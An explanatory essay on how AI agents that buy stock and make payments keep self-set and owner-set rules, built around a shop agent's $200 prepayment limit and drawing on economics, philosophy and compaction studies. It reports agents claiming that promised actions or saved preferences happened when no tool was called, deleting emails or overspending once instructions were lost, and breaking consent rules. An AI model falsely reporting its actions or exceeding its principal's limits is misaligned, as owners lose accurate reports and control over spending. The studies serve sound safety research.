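# Commitment and self-binding rules in autonomous agents that handle money or contracts

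## What is a self-set rule, and how does an agent handle money?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, web search and payments. Some agents now buy stock, set prices and choose suppliers for a principal, the person or firm they act for. This work runs for weeks or months, and during it the agent encounters rules set earlier by the principal or by the agent itself. A rule that the agent adopted for its own later conduct is a self-set rule. Breaking either kind of rule can look profitable at the time. Researchers who study commitment in agents ask when an agent will keep its rule anyway, and why anyone who deals with the agent should expect it to.

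Agents of this sort already run small shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an instance of the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a shop in the company's office using tools for web search, email and note-taking. The model did not know that the wholesaler it emailed was really Andon Labs, a company that tests agents. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of seven vending machines at AI and AI-adjacent companies. According to its *Safety Report August 2025*, the agents decide what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, while people restock the machines for a fee.

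Suppose a shop agent like these has $2,000 in its account. Early on, without being told to, it writes in its notes, "never prepay more than $200 to a supplier that has not yet delivered".

### One order, from quote to refund

The agent asks a wholesaler to quote for 300 cans of iced coffee. The wholesaler quotes $900, with half due in advance and delivery in ten days. The agent has only text to go on, an email and perhaps a price list, and cannot visit the warehouse. It can negotiate, ask another supplier or drop the matter. Although it cannot unsend its enquiry, sending it did not commit the agent to anything.

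Convention determines what the quote commits the wholesaler to. Singh points out in *Commitments in multiagent systems* that a broker's price quote for a stock only reports the last known trade, whereas a merchant's quote to a customer is usually an offer to sell. A quote between businesses may stay open for 30 days, and an airline fare for a minute. An agent that assumes the wrong convention may believe the seller is bound by a quoted price when it isn't.

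The agent then makes a contract, which may be just an email containing the word "agreed". By sending it, the agent enters an agreement, which is an undertaking to another party, whether or not a court would enforce it. The agent cannot cancel the agreement alone. It can ask the wholesaler to release it from the agreement, or it can break its word.

Computer scientists write such undertakings as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), meaning that the debtor owes the creditor the consequent once the antecedent holds. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, gives the example C(buyer, seller, goods, pay). This commitment is conditional until the goods arrive. It then becomes "detached", meaning that the buyer owes the money outright. It is satisfied if the buyer pays and violated if the buyer never does. If neither goods nor payment ever comes, the commitment expires without being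 violated.

In that sequence the goods come first, as in the example purchase in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, so a rule about prepayment doesn't apply. The wholesaler, however, wants $450 of the price before delivery, so the agent has to apply its rule before it writes "agreed". Once it has agreed to pay the deposit, it must break either the rule or the agreement. It should make a counter-offer instead, say $200 now and $700 on delivery.

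At the payment stage the agent sees a form, or a tool that takes a payee and an amount, and afterwards a confirmation. It can pay, pay part or wait. Whether it can undo the payment depends on the method. A card holder can dispute a charge with the card issuer, but a confirmed cryptocurrency transfer is a final payment, one that the payer can no longer reverse. (With escrow, where a third party holds the money until agreed conditions are met, that point comes later.)

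The agent knows least at the delivery stage, when it relies on a tracking page, an email from the wholesaler or a message from whoever opened the boxes. Problems at this stage are common enough that Andon Labs built them into *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation of a year in the vending business. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark lists adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries among the things the agent must handle. The agent can confirm receipt, complain or wait, and a confirmation is hard to withdraw if it triggers payment of the balance. The note's wording also leaves unclear whether the supplier has "delivered" if only 20 of the 300 cans arrive, so the agent has to interpret its own rule while it wants the other 280.

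Finally, suppose half the cans are dented and the wholesaler promises to refund $450 within a week. The agent now has a claim on the wholesaler. It can press the claim or dispute the charge, but it cannot take the money itself, and it has to remember to check that the refund came.

Remembering is hard because the agent may not be running between these stages. If it starts up only when someone writes to it, "I'll send the balance on Friday" is an empty commitment, the term Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use in *Empty Commitments* for a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out. They gave requests such as "remind me tomorrow" to four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters that had no tools. The models made empty promises in 37.2% of their replies, and in another 8.7% they reported an action that never took place. OpenAI's far stronger GPT-6.1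 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies, though it also graded its own answers.

### How the agent's past reaches its present

Writing a rule down does not change the model that wrote it. Older knowledge-based systems had a "tell" operation that put a new fact into a permanent store. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) explain in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that a language model has no such operation. A fact in the prompt affects only the current session, and changing what the model has learned takes retraining. The $200 rule can therefore influence a payment only if its text is in the prompt when the payment comes up.

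An agent's model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, notes, memory and limits. At every step the scaffold assembles instructions, recent messages and tool results, and the model produces its next action from them. This must all fit in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Large windows hold about a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read), but Epoch AI estimates that a full simulated year of shopkeeping takes many millions, so old text has to be removed. Usually the scaffold has the model summarise its work so far, then discards the original and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. Anthropic gave its shopkeeper a note-taking tool because notes are kept in a file outside the window, but they help only when the agent opens the file again.

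So the rule has to come through the trimming, the agent has to notice it, and then the agent has to act on it.

The evidence on the first of these is discouraging. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, then checked which rules each summary still contained. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth was missing 1.93, even though the scaffold had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. In real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model keeps what it needs to continue, and a prohibition is needed only to continue *correctly*. If so, the shop agent's summary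 will keep the 300 cans and may well lose the $200. Models differ a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Both are some way behind the best models of late 2026, which may write better summaries.

Losing an instruction during compaction changes what agents do. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but delete nothing until told. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

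*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) includes the test most similar to the shop's situation, a task that forbade purchases above $100. With the rules in full view, none of the seven models broke any rules in this or the other eight tasks. After the context was compacted into a summary, violations of the spending limit rose by 43 percentage points, and the violation rate across all nine tasks rose from 0% to 30%. Compaction increased violations of arbitrary house rules much more than violations of norms the models already held from training, such as refusing to disclose a customer's social security number. A $200 ceiling is a highly arbitrary house rule. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, and in a separate test, lengthening them from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%.

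Where a rule is stored also affects whether the agent follows it after compaction. Chen delivered the same policies through different channels. Compaction caused no extra violations when a policy was in the system message, the standing instructions that a scaffold normally leaves untouched, but violations rose by 45 points when the policy was an entry in the agent's memory, where a self-set rule is normally kept. The obvious fix is to store rules separately from the summary and restore them after each compaction. Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of constraints this way, compared with 17% on average without it, and Chen's version brought violations back to zero in the main test.

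That repair works only if the rule was stored. When Tang and colleagues gave their four small models a memory tool, the models claimed in 10.4% of replies that a preference "has been saved" without having called the tool. In a small experiment in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), an agent playing a puzzle game kept to its plan as long as the scaffold held its commitments in a separate store, and abandoned the plan when the experimenters took the store away. Only two of the runs without the store gave a usable measurement, so this is at most weak evidence that the agent needed the store to keep its commitments.

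An agent can also stop following a rule that is still in its context window. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) compared compliance with prohibitions and requirements as conversations grew. For Mistral Large 3, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. A shop agent with this problem would still log every payment as required, including payments its rules prohibit. The effect is not universal, since Chen saw no violations from GLM-5.1 in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. Still, it may be worth phrasing the rule as a requirement ("before any payment, look up whether this supplier has delivered") as well as a prohibition.

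An agent may break a rule even when it has just read it. When Wang and colleagues restated the lost instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that arrange medical care for simulated patients, agents opened the guide on when to obtain consent in 76% of runs and often then broke it, for instance by scheduling care without the patient's permission. Runs in which the agent got everything done but broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for runs with no violations, so haste does not explain the failures.

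### Five readings of the $200 rule

All this evidence is about instructions that someone gave an agent, so applying it to self-set rules is an inference. The inference is reasonable for compaction, since a summary can lose either kind of text. Instructions and self-set rules differ in other ways. Three other things are easily confused with them, and the same $200 can appear in all five.

| | In the shop | Who can lift it | If the agent goes against it |
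|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | The agent plans to pay this wholesaler $200 today | The agent | It has changed its plan |
| Self-set rule | The line in its notes | The agent | A lapse, visible only to someone who reads the notes |
| Instruction | The owner writes: "Don't prepay more than $200" | The owner | Disobedience to the principal |
| Promise to a counterparty | The agent writes to the wholesaler: "We will pay $200 now and $700 on delivery" | The wholesaler | A broken agreement, about which the wholesaler can complain |
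| Software limit | The payment tool rejects larger advances | Whoever controls the software | The payment fails |

A lapse here means an action that breaks a rule or agreement still in force, and a counterparty is the other side of a trade, payment or contract.

People most often confuse promises with intentions. In Singh's example, an airline sells 120 tickets for 100 seats. It has a commitment to every passenger but cannot have the goal of boarding them all. So knowing what an agent has promised is not enough to know what it is trying to do. Singh also distinguishes commitments from policies, by which he means an agent's private ways of deciding how to act. The $200 note is a policy in this sense. The wholesaler has no claim under it and need not know it exists.

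The software limit is different in kind because it leaves the agent no commitment to keep. Singh calls this regimentation, a term from Jones and Sergot, and observes that it generally removes the need to model commitments. An agent that never prepays $450 because the tool blocks the payment has not shown whether it is reliable. If the agent asked for the limit, the limit is a precommitment device, meaning something arranged in advance that removes a later option or makes it less attractive.

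### Commitment in agent theory

Computer scientists began with the first row of the table. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) tried to specify when an artificial agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal *p* if it wants *p* to become true, believes that *p* is not true yet, and will not give *p* up until it believes either that *p* has come about or that it never will. An intention to act is then a persistent goal of having done the act knowingly. They built on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. According to a 1994 survey page headed *Cohen and Levesque*, Bratman held that intentions also work as a filter, so an agent should not take on a new intention that conflicts with the ones it has. A shop agent that intends to keep $700 for the coffee should not also intend to spend it on crisps.

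In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff call an agent with this kind of persistence "fanatically committed". Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, thought the definition too strict and the natural way of loosening it worse. For example, Joe intends to go to Mars but drops the idea when he learns what the training involves. This is sensible, but the strict definition rules it out because he believes neither that he has been to Mars nor that he never could go. The looser definition has an agent keep an intention for as long as keeping it is worthwhile. This is true of any rational agent, and it makes the intention useless because the agent still has to work out at every moment what is best.

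Singh proposed measuring commitment by the effort or resources an agent will put in before it reconsiders. A committed agent misses some opportunities, but it doesn't spend all its time deliberating. When time to think is limited, occasional careful thought often works better than frequent poor reasoning. This is a good part of the case for the $200 rule, because the agent thinks about deposits once, calmly, instead of every time a wholesaler presses for one.

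In the same paper, Singh noted that an agent with an intention is committed "by himself, as it were", and to no one else. Trade also needs commitments between agents. Researchers first tried to model these as nested beliefs, in which each party believes that the other believes that the deal is on, and so on. Singh came to regard this as a mistake. If Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, the offer stands whatever either of them privately believes, and Alessia can complain if Bianca doesn't deliver it.

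*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) accordingly defines a commitment as a relation, C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*). The debtor *x* owes it to the creditor *y* to bring about the condition *p*. This happens within a group *G*, whose norms apply and which settles disputes. For the coffee order, *G* could be an online marketplace. The debtor can create a commitment, but can cancel it only as far as the group's policies allow. Only the creditor or the group can release the debtor. Commitments can pass to a new debtor or a new creditor.

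If we write the note about prepayment in this form, *x* is the shop agent and *p* is that no supplier ever holds more than $200 of the agent's money for goods it hasn't delivered. The only possible *y* is the agent itself. The agent is then both the debtor and the party that can release the debtor, so it can still release itself when a wholesaler offers a third off for $450 up front.

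## Why would an agent restrict its own later choices?

An agent has reason to want a rule it can't release itself from only if it expects to choose badly later. Otherwise, extra options usually do no harm, because the agent can ignore the ones it doesn't want. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) gives the classic explanation of why an agent may benefit from giving up an option. The plan that looks best to an agent today is generally one it will abandon later, even if nothing unexpected happens. Economists call this time inconsistency.

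### How a preference reverses

Suppose an agent values money it can have today in full and all later money at 0.6 of its face value. It must choose between $100 on day 10 and $140 on day 11. On day 0 both sums lie in the future, so the agent values the $100 at $60 and the $140 at $84, and it plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 10 the $100 is available immediately, so the agent values it at the full $100, while the $140 is a day away and still valued at $84. The agent takes the $100, although it has learned nothing new since it made its plan.

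On day 0, a device that forces the agent to wait is worth $84 − $60 = $24 to it. The agent would pay up to $24 that day, or up to $40 if the fee came out of the $140, because it also weights a later fee by 0.6. On day 10, the same agent would pay up to $16 to escape the device. Strotz thought such regret was normal, because a precommitment that nobody ever regretted would have had no purpose.

Impatience alone does not produce the reversal. An agent that multiplies by 0.6 for every day of delay is far more impatient, but it prefers the $100 on day 0 and still prefers it on day 10. With a factor of 0.9 per day it would prefer the $140 on both dates. Strotz wrote the value that an agent at time τ puts on a whole stream of consumption as

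Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

Here u is the satisfaction from consuming C at date t, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away t is. He proved that the agent will still choose its original plan at every later date only if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, that is, if it discounts at a constant rate. The relative weight of any two dates then stays the same as they approach. In the example it changes, because days 10 and 11 had equal weight on day 0 but weights of 1 and 0.6 on day 10.

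An agent that foresees the reversal can precommit. Strotz thought people did this all the time through insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs. He took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. The agent can instead choose the best plan among those it will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. An agent that plans this way would not order $130 of stock payable on day 11, because it expects to have taken the $100.

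Stable preferences can cause similar trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring ones. Each week he may go up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. Each step looks worth taking, but together they lead to excruciating pain. In the same way, a shop agent with a $200 limit can reach a $900 prepayment if it stretches the limit by another $10 whenever a supplier asks, because $10 hardly matters.

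### Ropes, wax and precedents

Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The crew row past with wax in their ears. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story to develop a general account of self-binding. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he says that people bind themselves against passion, changes in what they want, and time inconsistency. They do this by removing an option, making it more expensive, delaying it, or keeping themselves from learning about it. For the shop agent, these methods might be a payment tool that rejects large deposits, a penalty for making one, a day's wait before the money leaves, and a filter that deletes suppliers' special offers before the agent reads them.

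Elster once treated constitutions as a society's way of binding itself, but he later came to think that people in politics mostly bind others. Even Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, also plugged his rowers' ears. Similarly, owners impose most of the limits on today's agents.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, a magazine essay that shares Elster's title, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. They can choose between his two conflicting orders only because the first told them what to do about the second. Likewise, if an agent asks for a spending limit on Monday and asks on Thursday to have it lifted, someone must have specified on Monday how the software should handle the later request.

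The psychologist George Ainslie described how people can bind themselves without outside constraints. A person with a personal rule treats each choice as a precedent for the whole series, so one lapse predicts the next. Suppose the agent above will face its choice twice and treats its first decision as a forecast of its second. At the first choice, taking the small sum both times is worth 100 + 60 = 160 to it, and waiting both times is worth 84 + 84 = 168. The agent therefore waits, though it would have taken the $100 if it had considered the first choice alone.

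The rule is vulnerable to the thought "just this once". If the agent believes it can take the $100 now and still wait next time, it expects 100 + 84 = 184, more than it expects from keeping the rule. So the rule works only while the agent believes that one exception would make others more likely. *Willpower and Personal Rules*, by Bénabou and Tirole, studies how far convenient distortions of memory and attribution limit this kind of self-control. Someone who forgets a lapse, or blames it on unusual circumstances, won't see it as a precedent. A clear limit helps, because "never more than $200" leaves less room for argument than "avoid large deposits".

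### Rules against discretion

An agent may need to bind itself even if it has no weakness. According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, until 1977 arguments for fixed monetary rules faced the apparently decisive objection that a policymaker with a free hand could do whatever a good rule would do. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this objection did not account for other people's choices, which depend partly on what they expect the policymaker to do later.

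"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses a flood plain as its simplest case. The government would prefer that nobody build there, but once houses are built, its best course is to pay for dams and levees. People can work this out in advance, so they build, and the government pays. If it could commit to never protecting the plain, rational people would live elsewhere and no dams or levees would be needed. Patents present the same problem. Once an invention exists, society does best to let everyone use it, but if inventors expected the government to act on that reasoning, there would be fewer inventions.

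Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each period's choice is the best one available, given what has already happened and given that later choices will follow the same method. In a two-period model, people's first decision depends on what they expect the government to do in the second period. By then people have already made that decision, so a government choosing case by case ignores how their expectations of its choice influenced them. The best overall plan accounts for that influence, so it is usually not consistent.

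They applied the argument to inflation with the equation

unemployment = λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation) + natural rate

where λ is now just a positive constant. A government that decides afresh each year is tempted to create a little more inflation than people expect, because that would lower unemployment. People expect this too. Expected and actual inflation rise together, the bracket comes to zero, and the country has higher inflation with no fewer people out of work. Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymakers in their model are neither stupid nor shortsighted. They consider the whole future every time and still do worse than a fixed rule would.

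The shop agent is in the same position as the government when it deals with a wholesaler that understands how it decides. If the agent judges every deposit on its merits, the wholesaler can hold out until the shelves are nearly empty, when paying $450 in advance is better than having nothing to sell. A firm $200 limit removes the reason to hold out, provided the wholesaler knows about the limit and believes the agent will keep to it.

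### Keeping a rule when breaking it looks better

An agent's reason for adopting a rule may have passed by the time it must act on the rule. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) raises the question of whether the agent should still keep it. A billionaire offers someone $1 million for *intending*, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A person who forms the intention receives the money hours before the time for drinking and keeps it whether or not they drink. The terms forbid hypnotists and self-imposed penalties. By the afternoon, drinking can bring only illness. Anyone who sees this at midnight will expect not to drink, and presumably cannot intend to do what they are confident they won't do.

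In an example from Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is stranded in a desert. A driver who can tell when people are lying offers a lift in return for payment in town. Once in town, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying. A hitchhiker who at each moment chooses whatever is best from then on therefore cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves without them.

The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defended resolute choice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view, a rational agent deliberates in whatever way best serves its concerns, even if that way doesn't pick the best action at every step. Their best evidence is that agents who deliberate this way get better results. In the toxin puzzle, someone who will stick to a plan that was worth adopting gets the million and is ill for a day, while someone who reconsiders at every step gets nothing. They conclude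 that drinking the toxin is rational, even required, for anyone who was right to adopt the plan.

Critics reply that a useful disposition can still produce foolish acts. In Parfit's example, a robber threatens a man's family, and the man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational so that threats no longer work on him. He was wise to take the drug, but what he says while raving is still not sensible. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, similarly argues that a rational intention does not make the act rational, and that Gauthier's argument therefore fails. Philosophers also still dispute exactly which limits on forming intentions the puzzle reveals, according to Rudy-Hiller (2019) in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*.

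Someone building an agent doesn't have to settle much of this dispute. Both sides can agree that an agent that will pay the driver is the better one to send into the desert, even though they disagree about whether to call the payment rational once the agent has been rescued.

The $200 rule is also an easier case than the toxin, because the benefit comes from the bad deposits the shop agent doesn't pay, not from a reward for merely intending to keep the rule. The harder challenge is the charge of rule worship, which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart brought against utilitarians who would keep a generally useful rule even when they knew that breaking it would do more good. If the agent knows that this wholesaler is sound and the discount is real, refusing seems pointless. The obvious reply is that the agent seldom knows this. It only feels sure, and a persuasive email would make it feel sure in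 the bad cases as well. This justifies the rule as protection against the agent's poor judgement, but it gives no reason to keep the rule in a case where that judgement is good.

Michael Bratman, whose work on intention Cohen and Levesque drew on, looked for a position between resolute choice and sophisticated choice, in which people decide afresh each time. According to Alberts's *Bratman on Intending*, he objected that resolute choice does not let people change course when they have good reason to, and that sophisticated choice cannot explain why people should sometimes keep an intention even though they now prefer something else.

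In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) considers a diner who wants to work after dinner and has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. Each evening, when the second glass is offered, the diner briefly prefers to drink it. People have limited time to think, so it often makes sense not to reopen a settled question. If the diner does reopen it, the policy still gets the benefit of the doubt, as long as the diner trusts how it was formed. But a clear present preference normally overrides the policy, and denying this would be "policy worship", Bratman's version of Smart's charge of "rule worship". The wine is an exception because the diner knows that giving in will bring regret and that holding out won't. The same test counts against drinking the toxin in Kavka's toxin puzzle, since a person who already has the million won't regret leaving it undrunk.

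Bratman's second argument does not depend on regret. The policy guides the diner's conduct over months, so it has a better claim to represent where the diner stands than the wish for a second glass "just this once", which guides only what the diner does at that moment.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resolve matters so much. In their example, someone takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing never ruins the memo, but the person has to stop at some point. Any reasonable point will do, whether or not they planned it. This argument is convincing for browsing, where no single second is decisive, but less convincing for deposits, because a single one can empty the account.

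The regret test also works poorly for deposits. The diner knows what tomorrow will feel like, but the shop agent will regret a $450 deposit mainly if the coffee never arrives, and the agent doesn't know whether it will. For a risk like this, it is more useful to estimate, before any offer comes in, what the rule saves and costs.

### When binding pays

Consider one large order. Let *p* be the chance that an agent with a free hand would make a harmful exception to its rule, and *L* the loss if it did. Let *q* be the chance that it would make a justified exception, and *V* the gain from that. With a free hand, the agent can expect exceptions to bring it *qV* − *pL*. If it cannot make exceptions, it gets zero. Binding therefore pays when

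*pL* > *qV*

and if the device itself costs *c*, when *pL* − *qV* > *c*.

For the $200 rule, suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent would pay the whole $900 in advance to a supplier that never delivers, and a 5% chance of a justified exception worth $400, perhaps because a reliable wholesaler is clearing its warehouse. Then *pL* is 0.1 × $900 = $90 and *qV* is 0.05 × $400 = $20. The rule is worth $70 per order, so the agent should accept any commitment device that costs less than $70 per order.

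These figures are invented, but they show what the answer depends on. With the other numbers fixed, the rule saves money only if the chance of a harmful lapse is above about 2.2%. An agent that judged suppliers well enough to bring the chance down to 2% would lose $2 per order by keeping the rule. The term *qV* also explains why people don't precommit more often, a question that puzzled Strotz. He answered that the future is uncertain and people will pay to keep their options open.

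The agent has to estimate the risk in advance. If it recalculates when a wholesaler offers a one-third discount, it will probably decide that this particular supplier carries almost no risk, and it will again be judging each case on its merits.

### Escape clauses

One could add an exception to the rule, such as "unless the shop is about to run out of stock", to try to recover the $20 while keeping the $90 of protection. Kydland and Prescott similarly wanted policy rules that would be hard and slow to change "in all but emergency situations".

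The value of such a clause depends on which exceptions it admits. If it admits every justified exception and no harmful ones, it adds $20 per order to the value of the strict rule. If it also admits half the harmful ones, the agent gains $20 but loses $45, which leaves it $25 per order worse off than under the strict rule. If it admits all of them, the effect is the same as having no rule. To break even, a clause that admits every justified exception has to keep out at least 78% of the harmful ones.

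The emergency clause can reopen the original problem because someone has to decide whether the emergency is real. If the agent decides, it does so when it wants the exception. By its own valuation on day 10, the agent waiting for $140 would gain 16 from any excuse to take the $100 instead. Suppliers can also create the excuse. Once they learn that an empty shelf permits a larger deposit, they have a reason to deliver late and to describe every offer as the last chance.

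A waiting period works better against discounting. If the agent must request any exception a day ahead, it doesn't ask, because on day 9 the two sums still count as 60 and 84. Kydland and Prescott suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after two years, and Strotz, for a similar reason, trusted people to decide how much to save and spend starting a couple of years from now. But some real emergencies cannot wait, and the shop then loses the $400. The exception could instead depend on something neither the agent nor the supplier controls, such as the owner's approval, though the rule's reliability then depends on how carefully the owner reviews requests.

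### How well the theory fits language models

Strotz's agent changes its mind at times it can predict, but a language-model agent may change course for reasons unrelated to how soon the money comes. The rule may have dropped out of its context window, its owner may have sent another message, or a supplier may have persuaded it. The inequality *pL* > *qV* still applies, because it depends on how often the agent makes a harmful exception, not on why it makes one. The theory's remedies fit less well, since each was designed for a particular cause.

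Losing the text of a rule is the problem least like that of Ulysses and the Sirens, because it involves no temptation. An agent whose summary no longer contains the $200 limit can exceed it without knowing that the rule exists. A waiting period won't help, because a rule that is missing on day 9 will still be missing on day 10. Precedents won't help either if the record of earlier lapses disappeared along with the rule. Ainslie's mechanism, which relies on one lapse being evidence of the next, should otherwise suit language models. Two runs of the same model on similar text tend to behave alike, so one lapse may be even better evidence of the next than it is in a person. The agent needs a limit that works whether or not the agent remembers it.

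Pelc's question has a different answer when the owner gives new instructions. If the owner decides to allow $500 deposits, the agent should drop its own $200 limit, and this is not a lapse. A device that held the agent to the old limit would bind the owner, who never agreed to it. The software should therefore rank orders by who sent them as well as by which came first, and give a request to lift the limit less weight if it comes from the agent than if it comes from the owner. Anyone who can impersonate the owner could then get the limit lifted.

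Persuasion is closest to the original story, because an outsider says something that changes what the agent prefers. Discounting is a poor model of persuasion because it has no aim, while a dishonest supplier can choose its moment and try another argument if the first one fails. The value of *p* therefore depends on who is writing to the agent. Kydland and Prescott's model fits better, because the other side studies how the agent decides and adjusts its own behavior. Honest evidence reaches the agent in the same form as a sales pitch, which is a problem for any rule. An agent that refuses to read either is safe from the pitch but will also miss the warehouse clearance.

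It is also unclear whose later choices the agent is restricting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses only agents that keep some large, lasting concerns through all their choices, and says that inconsistency may be inevitable for an agent without any. Bratman's regret test likewise assumes a later self that will look back on the choice and care about it. A shop agent that starts afresh for every email may have no lasting concerns beyond those its instructions and notes give it each time. But the owner has a lasting concern for the money in the account, and that alone can justify the $200 limit, even if nothing in the agent lasts long enough to regret a bad deposit.

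## How can an agent make a promise others can rely on?

A promise helps only if someone else relies on it, whereas a rule like the $200 limit protects the shop's money even if nobody outside the shop knows about it. Economists call a commitment credible when the other side has good reason to expect the agent to keep it. A commitment is hardest to make credible in a single sale between strangers.

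Suppose a shop agent can buy a case of coffee for $80, payable in advance, from a seller it will never deal with again. The case costs the seller $60 to supply, and the shop can resell it for $110. If the seller delivers, it makes $20 and the shop makes $30. If the seller keeps the money and sends nothing, it makes $80. The shop agent can work this out beforehand, so it doesn't pay, and both sides miss a profitable trade.

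The seller's agent could write "we always deliver". This is cheap talk, a statement of intention that the seller can make freely and break without penalty. A dishonest seller can write it as easily as an honest one, and cheating is just as profitable after the statement is made. When language models in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) announced their moves before playing, some treated the announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk.

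*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the observation that players can improve their outcome by committing in advance, for instance by handing the decision to a delegate with an instruction that nobody can reverse. Ulysses tied himself up because he expected to want the wrong thing later, but the seller gives up the option of keeping the money so that the shop will pay. As *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes, this works only if the other party believes in the commitment. The seller therefore has to make cheating at least $60 less attractive in a way the shop can check.

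### Repeated dealing

One way is to make future trade depend on present honesty. Suppose the shop buys a case every week for as long as the seller delivers, and stops for good the first time it doesn't. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let *h* be the seller's profit from an honest trade ($20) and *g* the extra it gets by cheating once ($60). Let δ be the weight the seller gives today to next week's trade, which reflects both the chance that the trade will happen and any discount for delay. Honest dealing is then worth

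h + δh + δ²h + … = h / (1 − δ)

Cheating is worth *g* + *h* now and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays if h / (1 − δ) is at least g + h, which rearranges to

δ ≥ g / (g + h)

In the example, the threshold is 60/80 = 0.75. At that weight, the seller values all its future trades at $60, which is what it would gain by cheating. At 0.8 it values them at $80, so it delivers, while at 0.7 it values them at about $47, so it cheats.

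With prepayment, *g* + *h* is the deposit, which is what a seller keeps by cheating. The $200 limit therefore caps the shop's loss and also makes the wholesaler's promise more credible. Suppose the wholesaler makes $180 on each $900 order. If the shop pays everything in advance, the wholesaler stays honest only at a weight of 0.8 or more. The threshold falls to 0.6 if the shop pays half in advance, and to 0.1 if it pays $200. The smaller deposit moves some of the risk to the wholesaler, which must trust the shop to pay the other $700.

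Repeated dealing fails if both sides know which trade is the last. The seller will cheat on that one, so the shop won't pay for it. The seller then has no later sale to lose by cheating on the second-to-last trade, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier trade, back to the first. Repeated dealing can also fail when orders grow. A seller that has delivered ten small cases and then receives $900 in advance gains $720 by cheating. It would have to expect the equivalent of 36 more small trades for honesty to be worthwhile.

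### Bonds and reputations

A bond works even between parties that will never meet again. The seller deposits a sum *D* with a third party and forfeits it if it cheats. If cheating comes to light with probability *p*, honesty pays when

p × D ≥ g

The seller must deposit at least $75 if the chance of detection is 80%, and at least $120, more than the price of the coffee, if the chance is 50%. An honest seller gets the deposit back and loses only the use of the money until then. Offering a bond is therefore much cheaper for honest sellers than for dishonest ones, which is not true of offering assurances.

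Mistakes weaken this advantage. If honest sellers also forfeit the bond 5% of the time, the bond has to rise to $80, and forfeits cost an honest seller an average of $4 of its $20 profit per sale. If the shop receives the forfeited bond, it also has a reason to complain about coffee that arrived in perfect condition.

Reputation extends repeated dealing to many buyers. Each may buy only once, but if they can all see the seller's record, one theft loses the seller sales to everyone. The threshold is the same as before, except that δ is now the weight on the next sale to anybody. *Conditional Recall* points out that this requires patient sellers and accurate monitoring. It also requires that sellers can't cheaply leave their record behind. If a new name costs $5 and buyers trust newcomers, a seller can cheat, rename itself and come out about $55 ahead every time. To prevent this, a fresh start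 has to cost around $60, as a fee or as profit lost while buyers are still wary, and honest newcomers must bear that cost too.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, observe that AI agents may lack the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity needs, because people can start and terminate them at will. An owner could run the same agent under ten names and drop any name that becomes known for broken promises. An owner can also keep a trusted name and replace the model behind it overnight. A record of kept and broken promises would be harder to shed if it were attached to the owner's registered company instead of the agent.

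### Promises conditional on other promises

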